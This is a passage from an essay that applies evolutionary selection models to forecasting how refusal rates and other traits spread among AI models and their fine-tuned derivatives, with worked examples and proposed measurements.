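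A simplified example with fixed tastes shows how outside data can limit the effect of user choice. Suppose 55% of a model's answers are in style A and the rest in style B, and that users who see one of each prefer A 60% of the time. If the next version trains only on the chosen answer from each pair, the share of style A becomes 0.55² + 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.6 = 60%. It reaches 65% in the version after that and keeps growing towards 100%. If half of the training data instead comes from an outside source with equal amounts of both styles, the share becomes 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 55% and stays there. If tastes also drift towards whichever style is more common, the 60% preference grows and style A spreads faster.

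Here the optimum moves towards the population, so a small early difference can decide the outcome. Under selection towards a fixed optimum, by contrast, S shrinks as the population gets closer. It is uncertain how much outside data is enough. Wei and colleagues' general bound is very cautious. For moderately sharp preferences (τ = 1), a guarantee based on that bound alone would require more than 99% outside data, although much less might be enough in practice.

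Models can also affect one another, as Muir's hens did. A popular model's answers end up in the data that developers use to train other models, including ones outside its family tree. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analysed two models that train on each other's output and their own. When a model trains in isolation, using more of the outputs that users prefer always brings it closer to their preferences. With two models, the gain can be smaller than expected or even reverse. The preferred outputs change the first model, its answers change the second, and the second model's answers return to the first as training data. This can happen even when enough real data keeps both models stable. The proofs assume a bowl-shaped training objective, which large neural networks do not have, but Zhang and colleagues also found the reversal in experiments.

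The breeder's equation has no term for either effect. Correcting for changing tastes would require measuring S over many months, and correcting for interactions would require tracing which models' answers developers train on, information that family trees do not contain.

### Where models are easier to forecast than animals

Some of the problems that spoil forecasts for wild animals may be smaller for AI models. One is working out what causes the selection. If users rank models by a published score and take the best, the score causes their choice, much as bone length did for the Blackface sheep. The separation condition would then hold for whatever the score measures. That would not make forecasts of other behaviours reliable, and the score still has to measure its own behaviour well. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge the same answers, the judges agreed closely on which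 were unnecessary refusals but differed substantially on which were harmful.

Another advantage is that some derivatives are near-exact copies, as compressed copies probably are. Their heritability is close to 1, so almost none of the trait is non-inherited and could be associated with popularity. Nearly all of S then reaches the next generation, whatever the reasons for people's choices.

Models are also easier to measure than animals. A biologist can weigh a vole only a few times before it dies, but anyone with a copy of a 2024 model can still run new tests on it. A sheep farmer needs pasture and labour for decades to keep an unselected control line, whereas a stored model can serve as the control and needs only disk space. Testers can also give old and new models the same prompts under the same settings on the same day, which avoids the kind of environmental change that hid the flycatchers'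 genetic gain.

Chance also seems to matter little when developers repeat the same fine-tuning. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes five training runs on the same 465 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The five models refused between 84.7% and 85.2% of the same toxic prompts. Their refusal rates had a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points on those prompts and 0.31 points on harmless ones. By comparison, the safety losses of the seven Llama derivatives in Han and Takahashi's test have a standard deviation of about 6 points. Most of the variation between siblings therefore probably comes from what their developers did, which a forecaster can in principle find out.

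The small figures cover only one recipe and one automatic refusal detector, and they leave out error from the detector and from the choice of prompts. With 655 toxic prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives an uncertainty of about 1.4 points in a refusal rate of 85%. Much of that error cancels when the parent and the derivative answer the same prompts.

None of these advantages helps with the arrival of new base families, which had the largest effect in the invented forecast. A forecaster can measure a new family precisely on the day it appears but still has to guess how many developers will adopt it.

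### Measurements that would improve a forecast

The most useful experiment would test whether refusal rate itself affects how many people build on a model. Soubki and colleagues describe an equivalent experiment that Malte Andersson did on African widowbirds in 1982. Andersson glued extra feathers to the very long tails of some males, and those males had more mating success. Because he changed only their tails, the added length must have caused the difference.

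A platform such as Hugging Face could come close to this. It could show models in a partly random order to a small share of visitors, to measure how much of a model's success comes from its position on the page. Developers could also release pairs of models that differ only in how often they refuse. Han and Takahashi's adapter, a small add-on that anyone can attach to a fine-tuned model or remove, would suit this. It raised the Llama group's safety scores by about 8.5 points, with little change in general ability or in refusals of harmless requests. If the two versions appeared under the same publisher's name, in random order, a difference in their number of derivatives would come from the refusals. The adapter had larger side effects on Qwen models, so a difference there could more easily have other causes.

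Testing parents and derivatives together would measure the effect of fine-tuning. With a standard deviation of 6 points, it takes about 36 derivatives to estimate the average shift with a standard error of 1 point, and seven give a standard error of 2.3. The average must also weight each parent by its number of derivatives, as the second term of the Price equation does. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the refusal rate by 0.02 in each of one parent's nine derivatives and by 0.08 in another parent's only derivative. A simple average over the two parents gives a fall of 0.05, but fine-tuning lowers the next generation's average by only 0.026.

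The forecast needs a separate measurement of the inherited part of the covariance. This is the covariance between a parent's number of derivatives and the refusal rate it passes on, as estimated by a test like that of Falk and colleagues. A random sample of parents would give an imprecise estimate, because a few models have most of the derivatives. If relative fitness has a standard deviation of 5 and inherited refusal rates have one of 0.18, a random sample of 1,000 parents gives a standard error of roughly 5 × 0.18/√1,000 = 0.03, which is three times the size of the inherited covariance of −0.01 in the example. Testing every parent with many derivatives and only a sample of the others would be far more efficient.

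Finally, forecasters should publish their predictions in advance and compare them with the simplest alternative, that nothing will change. A common score is

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast)² / (error of "no change")²

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one as accurate as predicting no change scores 0. In the invented example, the breeder's equation scores 1 − (0.072/0.024)² = −8. Using only the inherited covariance raises the score to −1, which is still worse than predicting no change. One month's result would be weak evidence, since a bad method can be lucky. Even a method's record on the direction of change takes a while to judge, because a monthly coin toss has a 7% chance of being right at least nine times in a year.
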